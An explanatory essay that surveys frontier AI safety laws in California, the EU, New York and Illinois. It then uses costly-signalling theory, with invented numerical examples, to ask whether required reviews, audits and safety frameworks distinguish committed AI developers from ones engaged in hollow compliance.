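# Whether required safety practices reveal which AI developers invest in safety

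## What the law requires of AI developers, and what the question asks

California and the European Union now require large developers of the most capable AI models to write down how they manage severe risks, to assess those risks and to report serious incidents to a public authority. New York and Illinois have passed laws that will add to these duties from 2027. Outsiders can read the safety plans and the reports that accompany each new model, and from 2028 they will also be able to read the findings of outside auditors. It is unclear whether these documents let anyone distinguish a developer that works hard on safety from one that only wants to look as if it does.

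A customer choosing between models, an engineer weighing a job offer and a regulator with a small staff can all find out that a developer followed a procedure, such as reviewing a model before releasing it. They cannot easily find out how thorough the review was, or whether anyone would have delayed the release if the results had been bad. Even employees of a large developer may know this only about their own part of the company.

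A hypothetical committed developer would spend on safety even if nobody were watching, while an image-driven one would spend only as far as others see the spending and reward it. An image-driven developer need not be reckless, because if customers watch closely and reward the right things, it will do most of what a committed developer does and differ only in the work nobody sees. Real companies fall between these two types, and one company can include both kinds of people, such as a testing team that would do its job unobserved and an executive who approves the team's budget because a large client asked about it. A company can also move closer to one type or the other when its leadership changes or a rival gets ahead.

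A required practice is a safety procedure that a law, regulator or court order obliges a developer to carry out, such as a review, a training course or an audit. Hollow compliance means going through the visible steps of a required practice without doing the work that would make it protect anyone. A small-scale example is students filling in an ethics questionnaire the night before the deadline, when they have already designed the study.

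"Safetywashing" means presenting a company or project as more helpful to AI safety than it is. The word is modeled on "greenwashing", the environmentalists' term for a company's misleading display of concern for nature. Some people in AI ethics were already using it in 2018, and from 2022 it caught on among researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. It is a broader and looser term than "hollow compliance", because a company can safetywash where no law applies, for example in a press release. Once a law prescribes a procedure, safetywashing can take the form of hollow compliance.

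### California: the developer writes the plan

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The new law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to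 more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers only harm that involves the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

Each large developer must publish a safety framework, a document stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics listed in the statute, including the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous, the use of outside evaluators and the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The statute leaves the developer to set the thresholds and decide which tests count, then requires it to follow its own framework. Scholars call this management-based regulation, meaning rules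 that require a firm to write and follow its own risk plan but leave the plan's content to the firm.

There are good reasons to let developers write their own safety frameworks, since legislators know less than developers about testing a new model and a fixed list of tests would become outdated. But this makes specific promises legally riskier than vague ones. A developer that promises ten weeks of testing and stops after eight has broken its framework, while one that promises "appropriate" testing and stops after two weeks probably has not.

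The second public document is the transparency report, due by the time of release. In it, a large developer must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state to what extent third-party evaluators took part. Read literally, the law would allow a developer to report that none did.

No California official has a routine duty to check whether any of this is true. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, and only the Attorney General can go to court to enforce it. That power has already drawn attention in a dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers must send it regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Both kinds of report are exempt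 from public records requests. From 2027 the Office will publish an anonymised, aggregated report on incidents each year, so a customer comparing two developers will learn roughly how many incidents there were but not which developers had them.

Employees may be the best source of information beyond developers' own documents, because some of them see the work being done. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it and pass the disclosures to officers and directors every quarter. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, lawmakers narrowed these protections before passage by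 removing contractors. They also changed the bill so that risk assessments for internal models would not be public.

### The European Union: a regulator that can open the model

The EU's AI Act applies at a lower level of training compute. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, says the Act's safety requirements bind any developer that has used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. The requirements have applied since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, and its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that the AI Office can now use that power.

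Most of the detail is in a code of practice, which developers may sign as a way of complying with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter. Meta declined, so it must show compliance by other adequate means and may face more requests for information and for access to its models. The code is more specific than anything in California law. Signatories must assess four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must set a security goal that covers at least non-state outside attackers and insider threats, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems. Independent outside evaluators must test each new model unless it qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Kodama and Chen also list what evaluators should receive where the risk calls for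 it, such as access to the model's internal activations and a version with few guardrails.

Even so, the developer still decides a good part of the content. Much of the code relies on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", and the company is the first to decide what they mean for a given model. The AI Office can disagree, and its powers are much stronger than California's. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says the Office can request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to correct what it finds. A public body can therefore compare a developer's documents with the model itself. Other outsiders benefit only if the Office tells them what it found, and during the first year its contact with developers took the form of technical dialogues.

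### New York and Illinois: a new office and an outside auditor

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The ban would have applied regardless of the paperwork that accompanied the model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version, which omits the ban, on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes this version as closer to the Californian law.

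The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now largely follows California's list of ten topics, but it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each. They still choose the content. The Act has no audit requirement and no whistleblower clause of its own. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can make rules and consider further reporting or publication duties, so the required practice could become more substantial without a new statute. Large developers must also file a statement of ownership and contacts with this office and pay a share of its costs.

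Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026, despite what Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call strong opposition from the Trump administration to any state law regulating AI developers. The law's framework and transparency duties closely follow California's, but it also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. That requirement has no counterpart in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as part of a wider shift from self-reported compliance to verification.

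How much an audit verifies depends on the details of the audit clause. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describes any material deviation. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

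The audit tests whether the developer complies with the Act's framework and transparency duties, which mainly require it to follow the plan it wrote. An auditor could therefore truthfully certify a company that kept every promise in a weak framework. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge of them have real authority. That assessment comes close to what an outsider wants to know, provided it isn't redacted. Nothing in the audit clause prevents a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

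### What a breach costs

| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Who enforces | Highest penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | AGORA |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (code of practice) | European Commission, through its AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Wilson Sonsini; Kodama and Chen |
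| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Attorney General; the new office for missing or false ownership statements | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Levi and colleagues |

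The American fines are small for companies of this size. An earlier version of SB 53 set the maximum at $10 million, but the California Legislature cut it to $1 million. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold for the heavier duties. For the largest developers it is negligible, unless there are many violations. The European maximum rises with turnover, and would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. A state fine might still hurt a company through publicity or through what a lawsuit reveals, but only if someone first discovers the breach.

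### What no law yet requires

Discussions of AI safety often bring up a minimum length of review before release, but these laws do not require one. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a developer to describe how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model, and they allow the transparency report to appear on the same day as the model. Illinois copies both provisions. The European code of practice comes closest to setting a minimum, recommending that evaluators have access to a model for at least twenty business days before release. A developer could follow that recommendation without giving the evaluators any say over the release date.

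The other is compulsory safety training for staff. SB 53 requires developers to give risk staff notice of their whistleblower rights, and signatories of the European code must inform workers of their whistleblower policy every year. Neither rule requires teaching staff how to test a model or when to stop a launch. Long reviews and safety training are still mostly proposals or company policy. A developer that holds back a finished model for a month of testing today has usually chosen to do so, and an observer can ask why. If a law required that month of testing, legal compliance would explain the delay.

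### Two jobs for one requirement

A requirement can raise the minimum amount of a safety practice that every developer must carry out. It can also reveal which developers are serious about safety. Success at one is poor evidence of success at the other.

A required safety practice could make AI models safer without revealing which developers care about safety. Suppose a law required twenty days of testing and every developer did exactly twenty. If the testing caught real faults, all the models would be safer, but an observer would know no more than before about which developers would have tested without the law. Economists call this a pooling outcome. In a separating outcome, developers that would have tested anyway act differently enough from the others for an observer to tell them apart. The reverse case is also possible. If only committed developers filled in a tedious form properly, the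 form might distinguish them fairly well while preventing no accidents.

Whether it matters more to raise the minimum standard or to show which developers exceed it depends on who is asking. A regulator who wants fewer accidents can be content with a higher minimum. A customer choosing between two developers that both meet the minimum, or an engineer deciding where to work, needs to know what each developer does beyond it. The California legislature seems to have wanted both. In SB 53's findings, it says that not all developers report consistently enough to protect the public, which is an argument for a minimum standard. It also hopes that a sound body of evidence will help policymakers "recognize leading safety practices", which would require developers' documents to differ in ways that reflect what the developers actually do.

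## Theory: when a costly practice tells developers apart

Employers judging applicants face the same problem as outsiders judging AI developers. An employer can't see how productive an applicant will be and may not find out for months after hiring, and every applicant has a reason to claim to be good at the work. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked when something an applicant has done, such as finishing a degree, gives the employer information that the applicant's claims can't. Economists, political scientists and biologists have since studied many kinds of costly signals, which are observable acts whose cost makes them evidence of something that can't be observed directly.

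### Spence's model step by step

Each applicant in the model is one of two types, worth either 1 or 2 to the employer, and only the applicant knows which. Applicants choose how much education to get. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones ½, where "cost" includes time and tedium as well as money. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, so any information it gives the employer comes from who chooses to get it.

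The employer starts out believing that applicants with at least a certain amount of education, which Spence calls y*, are worth 2 and all others are worth 1, and it offers wages to match. Applicants should therefore get either no education or exactly y*, because any other amount adds cost without raising the wage. A less productive applicant can take a wage of 1 with no education, or a wage of 2 minus the cost y*, and will skip education if y* is above 1. Education costs a more productive applicant half as much, so it is worth getting if y* is below 2. If the employer sets y* between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants get the education. The employer hires both groups, sees how they perform and finds that its belief was correct.

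This is a separating outcome. It requires that acting like the better type cost the worse type more than the reward is worth to it, and cost the better type less. When the reward is the same for both, the act must therefore cost the better type less than the worse type. Spence calls this a critical assumption. If education cost everyone the same, all applicants would respond to the offered wages in the same way, and the employer would learn nothing from a degree, however expensive it was.

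The model does not determine the threshold. An employer who requires 1.9 units of education sorts applicants no better than one who requires 1.1, and the extra education makes the people who get it worse off.

### A voluntary review in numbers

Suppose an AI developer can choose how long to review a finished model before release, and customers and recruits can see how long the review took. They can't see the developer's type, which is either committed or image-driven. The figures that follow are invented and in millions of dollars, and the weeks of review are counted from the end of the basic testing that both types would do anyway.

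Either developer gains 100 if observers believe it is committed. Each week of review reduces the committed developer's payoff by 5, net of the value of what it learns, and the image-driven developer's by 12. The image-driven developer therefore benefits only from a review shorter than 100 ÷ 12, or 8⅓ weeks, and the committed developer only from one shorter than 100 ÷ 5, or 20 weeks. If observers expect a committed developer to do a review of some length between these limits, and assume that a developer that does less is image-driven, only the committed developer will do it. If each week instead reduced both developers' payoffs by 10, both would have a limit of ten weeks, and no review length would separate them. The table gives each developer's gain from doing a review of the length that observers expect.

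| Length observers expect | Committed, at 5 a week | Image-driven, at 12 a week | Who reviews | Either developer, at 10 a week | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 80 | 52 | Both | 60 | Both |
| 9 weeks | 55 | −8 | Only the committed | 10 | Both |
| 15 weeks | 25 | −80 | Only the committed | −50 | Neither |
| 25 weeks | −25 | −200 | Neither | −150 | Neither |

In general, if the reward is B and a week of review costs the committed developer c and the image-driven one d, any review lasting between B/d and B/c weeks separates them. Raising both costs in the same proportion shifts this range to fewer weeks, but doesn't create a range if d is no greater than c.

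Even when costs differ, a review may not separate committed developers from uncommitted ones. Suppose half of all developers are committed, and observers who can't tell the two types apart value association with any developer at 50. Suppose also that observers draw no conclusion from a missing review and would accept only a fifteen-week review as proof of commitment. A committed developer gets 50 without the review and 25 with it (100 minus a cost of 75), so neither type does the review. Fifteen weeks would have separated the two types if observers had taken a missing review as a sign that a developer was uncommitted.

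Both types of developer can also settle on the same review. Suppose observers treat four weeks as normal and anything less as a bad sign, so they value a developer that complies at 50 and one that doesn't at zero. A four-week review costs the committed developer 20 and the image-driven one 48, so both comply and observers can't tell them apart. Spence points out that such pooling outcomes can be stable. A job requirement can persist because every applicant would lose by ignoring it, even though meeting it doesn't distinguish one applicant from another.

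Committed developers don't always benefit from the chance to prove their commitment. With these costs, the shortest review that distinguishes them from other developers leaves them with a payoff of about 58. If more than 58% of developers are committed, observers would already value an unknown developer at more than that, and committed developers would be better off if nobody used reviews as proof. So developers in a trusted industry might volunteer few signals, even if most of the trust were deserved. This calculation counts only the developers' gains, not any harm to other people that a longer review prevents.

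Separation also requires that developers can choose an amount within the range that only the lower-cost developer would find worthwhile. In Spence's example, education comes only in amounts of one or three units, but separation requires an amount between one and two. Similarly, if developers could choose only a standard one-week review or a six-month one, both would choose the one-week review, even though a week of review costs one developer more than the other.

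### Where a difference in cost could come from

During a week of review, a developer loses sales, pays its testers and gives its rivals time to catch up, whether or not it cares about the results. Suppose this costs both developers 12. The committed developer's net cost falls to 5 only because it learns things from the review that it would pay 7 a week to know. The image-driven developer has little use for a list of dangers that no customer would notice. It may prefer not to have the list, since a plaintiff could later use it to show that the company knew about the dangers.

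The difference therefore depends on what the review looks for. Both developers want to find bugs that crash the model in front of clients, so a review that mainly finds such bugs is worth about the same to both. Similarly, Spence argues that if education is productive enough compared with its cost, everyone gets a lot of it and it may stop working as a signal. A safety review should separate developers best when it searches for harms that would fall on strangers and be hard to trace to a particular model, because only a committed developer gains much from finding those. If the tests are too crude to find anything, the review costs both developers the full 12.

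Costs can also differ for reasons unrelated to commitment. A developer with a comfortable lead loses less from a month's delay than one whose rival is about to release a similar model, so an observer who took long reviews as proof of commitment might just be picking out the market leader. Spence mentions in passing that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not others, because its cost may be correlated with one kind of ability and not another. Similarly, a long review could be good evidence that a developer is rich but not that it is careful. Some cost differences are also temporary. An image-driven developer without a testing team pays more for its first review than a committed one that already employs testers, but most of that gap disappears once it hires its own.

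The cost of staff training probably differs less between the two developers than the cost of review does. An hour of training takes an hour from an engineer's other work at either company, but the committed developer gains something if its engineers then notice hazards and its managers listen. Good training could even be a nuisance for the image-driven developer, because engineers who have learned when a launch should stop might say so. A course of slides and a quiz would have neither effect. Training also costs too little to tell the developers apart. If a course costs the committed developer 1 and the image-driven developer 4, the ratio is larger than in the review example, but both will still run the course for a reward of 100.

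Any difference in what it costs developers to produce written safety documents may be disappearing. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models people who can produce a piece of work by hand or with AI help. Over part of the range of quality, the low type uses AI while the high type still works by hand. Under certain conditions, both submit work of the same quality, though at different costs. Writing a good safety framework used to require people who understood the risks, but a developer without them can now get a competent draft from its own model.

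Spence's model fits AI developers badly in two ways, which have opposite effects on how much outsiders can learn. First, employers in the model find out how productive their recruits are, so false beliefs don't last. Outsiders rarely get that kind of correction about a developer, since severe accidents are uncommon and a company that cuts corners may go years without one. They could go on believing that a nine-week review is a sign of commitment long after that had stopped being true. Second, Spence limited his model to markets in which the people sending signals appear so rarely that they have no reason to build a reputation for honesty. A few large AI developers release one model after another to much the same audience, so they have a reputation to protect, and outsiders may learn more from their record over several releases than the model allows for.

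### The handicap principle and its critics

Biologists had a similar puzzle about why females trust a male bird's plumage, since a male in poor condition would gain by looking healthy. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi suggested that showy features such as the peacock's train are believable because they make survival harder, and a weak male could not carry the burden. This became known as the handicap principle, and Zahavi later added that signals are wasteful and that the waste keeps them honest. Many biologists doubted the idea until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that he said vindicated it. According to *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Grafen concluded that any feature that signals quality must be a handicap.

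Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that biologists, including Grafen himself, misread Grafen's model. In the model, honest signals evolve if increasing the display costs a low-quality male more than a high-quality one, which is close to Spence's assumption about education. This doesn't require waste, because each male invests efficiently, displaying as much as its condition makes worthwhile, and benefits from signalling despite the cost. Penn and Számadó conclude from this and later theoretical work that the cost an honest signaller bears is neither necessary nor sufficient to keep signals honest. They want biologists to abandon the handicap principle.

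Some of the same researchers took this further in a later mathematical paper, *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023). They looked for every way of attaching costs to a signal that would make honesty the signaller's best choice. They split the cost into the cost of an honest signal and how that cost changes if the signaller exaggerates or understates. Only the change matters for honesty. The cost of an honest signal can be positive, zero or negative, and if it is negative, the honest signaller gains from signalling even before anyone responds.

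The review example works the same way. Suppose the committed developer learns so much from reviewing that each week leaves it 1 better off, while each week still leaves the image-driven developer 12 worse off. A nine-week review separates them perfectly, yet the committed developer sacrifices nothing, because it would have done the review with nobody watching. Publicly burning $50 million to prove that it is serious would be a real sacrifice for a developer, but it would cost an image-driven developer of the same size exactly as much. An observer who looks for sacrifice would be impressed by the burned money and overlook the review. It is better to judge a safety practice by how much worse off it would leave a developer that didn't care about safety.

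Penn and Számadó also note that honesty can come from differences in benefit. Suppose a week of review again costs both developers 10, but a reputation for commitment is worth 150 to the committed developer, perhaps because its best researchers would leave without it, and 100 to the other. A review lasting between ten and fifteen weeks would then separate the two, because only the committed developer would gain from it. But an image-driven developer that sells mainly to nervous banks might value the reputation more than a committed one does. If the two values were swapped, only the image-driven developer would gain from a review of that length, and the review would identify the wrong company as committed.

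### Four ways of paying for a signal

So far, the developer has borne the cost of its signal when sending it. Political scientists who study how governments make threats and promises believable also consider costs that fall later or only under certain conditions. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorted costs into four kinds by whether the sender bears them now or in the future and whether the amount depends on what the sender does next. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied these four kinds to AI in its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*.

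CSET focused mainly on how governments and companies could avoid misreading one another, but one of its case studies covers companies' release of language models, including Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude. It classifies public commitments to test models as tying hands, large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs, continuing verification of AI systems as an installment cost, and investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost. The safety practices expected of developers fit these same categories, and some fit more than one.

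| Kind of cost | When the developer pays | Whether later conduct changes the cost | Practices that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: it pays only if it breaks its word | Published safety frameworks |
| Sunk | At once | No | The delay and staff time of a review or training course |
| Installment | Later, often in stages | No | Yearly audits, repeated training |
| Reducible | At once | Yes: it recovers some of the cost by acting as it promised | Reviews and training whose lessons the developer uses |

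A published framework takes little effort to write, so its value as a signal comes from the penalty for breaking it. Developers that keep their promises avoid this penalty, which makes it an attractive way to tell developers apart. But the penalty has to be large enough to deter the others, and the promise has to be clear enough that a breach can be recognized. In the example, where a good reputation is worth 100, California's small fines would deter nobody, so most of the penalty would have to come from lost reputation.

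An observer learns almost nothing from the fee a developer pays for an audit, because it is about the same for a committed developer as for an image-driven one. This is true even though the audit resembles an installment cost, with a fee and staff time required every year. The audit is more useful because it makes broken promises in the framework more likely to be discovered, which raises the penalty an image-driven developer can expect for breaking one.

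A developer can't recover the weeks it spends on a review, but fixing the problems it finds can save money later on repairs, lawsuits and lost customers. A developer that files the results away bears the full cost. The net cost of 5 a week in the example assumes that the developer uses what it learned.

Quek also tested how people respond to each kind of cost. He recruited 1,707 American adults through an online task marketplace and gave them a scenario in which one country threatens war over a piece of territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out its threat. For sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 at no cost, 2.99 at low cost and 4.27 at high cost. Tied hands gave a similar pattern, with a significant rise only at high cost. For installment costs, even a high cost did not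 raise the rating significantly above the no-cost level. For reducible costs, by contrast, the rating rose at each step, from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95.

If the same held for AI developers, a modest review whose findings the company visibly used would impress people more than one that looked like pure expense. But the comparison between kinds of cost is shaky. Ratings of a threat that cost nothing ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on which kind of cost the question described, so the wording alone moved them by more than a point. At the highest cost, reducible costs and tied hands scored almost the same, at 4.95 and 4.91. The experiments also measured only what observers believe, not whether those beliefs would be right. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may think about such costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional.

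Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the four kinds to a harder case, in which the United States tries to convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty they see, which also applies to companies, is that the future gain from having deceived others may be so large that a bad actor will willingly send the signal and wait. In the review example, if the reward for being believed committed rises from 100 to 300, the range of review lengths that separates committed from uncommitted developers moves from 8⅓–20 weeks to 25–60 weeks. Both kinds of developer would then do a nine-week review, which previously only committed developers would have done. Since the commercial value of leading AI models has grown quickly, a practice that was informative a few years ago may no longer be.

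The other difficulty is that the sender can change. In standard models, a sender's type is fixed, but governments replace their officials, and people's aims shift as they gain power. A company can dismiss the executives who insisted on a long review. A developer's past sacrifices don't protect against this, because they are evidence only about the people who chose to make them. A commitment that would still be expensive to break under new management is more useful to someone who has to rely on the developer for years.

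### Signals that are hard to fake

Most of this theory is about states, job applicants or animals, but Rosenstock (2023) applies it directly to AI developers in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*. "Beneficence signaling" is her term for all the ways developers can convey to rivals, users, regulators and the public that their technology and the way they build it are good for society. It covers ethical principles, press releases, scores on fairness tests and agreements to independent audits. It also covers signals a company didn't intend, since observers can draw conclusions from anything it visibly does or fails to do.

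Rosenstock accepts that the people who write a company's ethical principles may sincerely describe what they intend. But the document can still be useless as a guide to what the company will do if nothing inside the company or in its market makes it act on those principles. She therefore says that outsiders should look for signals that are difficult to send unless what they indicate is true. Her example is the gazelle that leaps high into the air when it sees a predator, which a slow gazelle can't easily do. A poisonous frog's bright colours are much easier to copy, and some harmless frogs have them.

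When a signal can be faked, making it costly can keep it reliable, as long as the cost isn't too high for honest senders. Rosenstock supports this with a model she published with Cailin O'Connor in 2018. Players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or exploit each other, and a player who has exploited a partner can apologize to signal that it intends to cooperate from then on. Insincere apologies threaten to make all apologies worthless. Rosenstock and O'Connor found that cooperation could survive if apologies were costly or hard to fake, and that either property could substitute for the other.

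The review example illustrates this substitution. Suppose that outside experts who read the review's results could recognise an image-driven developer half the time, and that it would then lose the whole reward. Imitation would be worth 50 on average, so it would stop being worthwhile after a little over four weeks of review instead of more than eight. The committed developer could prove itself at half the expense. An observer who can influence what developers disclose therefore has reason to ask for checkable results before asking for a longer review.

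The 2018 result depends on two conditions. The same players must meet often enough for a signal to affect how they treat each other later, and enough of them must be willing to accept apologies at the start, at the risk of being exploited. AI developers probably meet the first condition. It is less certain that their audience still has enough goodwill to meet the second, and this may differ between customers and former employees.

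Rosenstock also warns that a signal can stop being informative once people rely on it. She cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Developers that did long reviews before anyone rewarded them presumably wanted the results. Once customers start to pay for nine weeks of review, other developers have a reason to find the cheapest activity that will pass for a nine-week review.

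## Theory: what changes when the practice is compulsory and can be faked

Suppose a law requires every developer to review a finished model for twelve weeks before release. At the same weekly costs as in the voluntary example, the review costs the committed developer 60 and the image-driven one 144, in invented millions of dollars. A voluntary twelve-week review could have shown which developer was committed, because no image-driven developer would pay 144 for a reward of 100. Under the law, both do the review if they stay in business, so an outsider who believed beforehand that half of all developers were committed has no reason to change that estimate.

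Only weeks beyond the required twelve can now work as a signal. For the reward of 100, the image-driven developer would add up to 8⅓ weeks and the committed one up to 20, so a total between 20⅓ and 32 weeks separates them. The law therefore raises what a committed developer needs to prove itself from a little over eight weeks, at a cost of about 42, to a little over twenty, at a cost of about 102.

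This assumes that the extra weeks are as useful as the early ones, which is doubtful. If the committed developer learns things worth only 2, instead of 7, in each week after the twelfth, its net cost for each of those weeks rises from 5 to 10, and only a review with between 8⅓ and 10 extra weeks separates the two developers. If it learns nothing in the extra weeks, no review length separates them. A high floor could therefore make compulsory the weeks in which the two developers' costs differ most, so that those weeks no longer help to distinguish them.

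Developers can still signal that they invest in safety by meeting legal requirements that don't apply to them. For example, California's heavier duties don't apply to smaller companies, so a smaller company that publishes summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments does so voluntarily.

### Screening by exit

A compulsory review would still reveal which developers are committed if it drove the image-driven ones out of the market. Suppose a model brings its developer 20 in other income, on top of the 100 it earns when outsiders believe the developer is committed. After paying for twelve weeks of review, the committed developer nets 60, while the image-driven one loses 24 and so leaves. Outsiders can then trust any developer that still sells models, without reading the reviews.

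With 20 of other income, any required length between 10 and 24 weeks has this effect. With 1,000 (a billion dollars), the law would have to require almost 92 weeks before an image-driven developer left. The largest AI developers have revenues in the billions. Revenue isn't profit, and a week's delay costs a large company more than a small one, so the real gap is smaller than the one calculated here. But a large developer goes on selling its previous model during the review. Leaving would make sense only if twelve weeks of delay wiped out everything it expected to earn from the new model. It could more easily avoid a single jurisdiction, for instance by releasing a model first outside the EU, a possibility that Qi (2026) raises in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*.

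Exit can also remove a committed developer and leave an image-driven one. In a market where outsiders value an unknown developer at 50, a committed start-up has only 5 of other income. The review costs it 60, so it loses 5 and closes. An image-driven giant with 1,000 of other income pays its 144 and stays in business. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that sells language model access to several competing businesses, and finds that overly strict safety rules might push it out of the market. In that model, exit depends on whether the company can still make a profit, which is a poor guide to how much it cares about safety.

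### Faking the review

So far the image-driven developer has reviewed its model honestly. It could instead start counting the twelve weeks while its engineers are still finishing the model, have a small team rerun tests the model has already passed, and write a long report. Suppose this hollow compliance costs 6 a week and outsiders can't distinguish it from an honest review.

Outsiders now learn less even from a voluntary review. At 6 a week, faking is worthwhile to the image-driven developer for up to 16⅔ weeks, so the range of review lengths that separates the two developers shrinks from 8⅓–20 weeks to 16⅔–20. The committed developer has to spend at least 83 to prove itself, which leaves it at most about 17 of the reward. If faking cost less than 5 a week, no length of review would separate them. By Spence's condition, a convincing fake must therefore cost the image-driven developer more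 than an honest review costs the committed one.

Under the law, faking the practice for twelve weeks costs 72. The image-driven developer with 20 of other income now nets 48 and stays, so exit no longer screens it out. The table shows what each developer nets if outsiders believe it is committed.

| Other income | Committed, honest review | Image-driven, honest review | Image-driven, hollow compliance |
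|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | −24 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 1,040 | 956 | 1,028 |

Outsiders would stop giving full credit to every developer that stayed. If half of all developers are committed and everyone stays, the credit falls to 50, and an image-driven developer with 20 of other income loses 2 by faking. A few of these developers would leave, raising the credit to 52, at which point the rest would break even. About 92% of image-driven developers would stay. For a developer with 1,000 of other income, the change in credit is too small to matter.

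A large developer that will stay in any case saves 72 by faking, so it fakes whenever the chance of detection multiplied by the loss on detection is below 72. At a 10% chance of detection, the loss has to reach 720 to deter it. A fine of that size would require 720 violations at SB 53's maximum of $1 million each, and the higher maximums in New York and Illinois hardly change this. The European maximum would reach €720 million for a company with a turnover of €24 billion, so it could deter the very largest developers if the Commission were willing to impose it in full.

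Exposure would also damage the developer's reputation. If the developer lost the entire reward of 100 and paid California's fine of 1, the chance of detection would have to exceed 71% to deter faking. Reaching that level would depend on auditors, inspectors and whistleblowers, but an auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason not to investigate too thoroughly.

### Why outside pressure blurs motives

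Real companies usually have several reasons for doing a review. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, study what an observer can learn from good conduct, such as volunteering, voting or giving blood, when people have mixed motives. Each person decides how much to contribute based on concern for the cause, material rewards or penalties, and the wish to look good. An observer sees only the contribution, which reflects all three motives combined.

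Suppose first that everyone cares equally about appearances. With no reward or penalty, people who contribute more must care more about the cause. Once there is a fine for contributing too little, a large contribution may come from concern for the cause or fear of the fine. In the simplest version of the model, the share of an unusually large contribution that an observer should attribute to real concern is 1 ÷ (1 + k²y²), where y is the size of the reward or penalty and k is how much people vary in their sensitivity to money divided by how much they vary in their concern for the cause. If k is 1, the share falls from 1 when y is 0 to 1/2 when y is 1 and 1/5 when y is 2.

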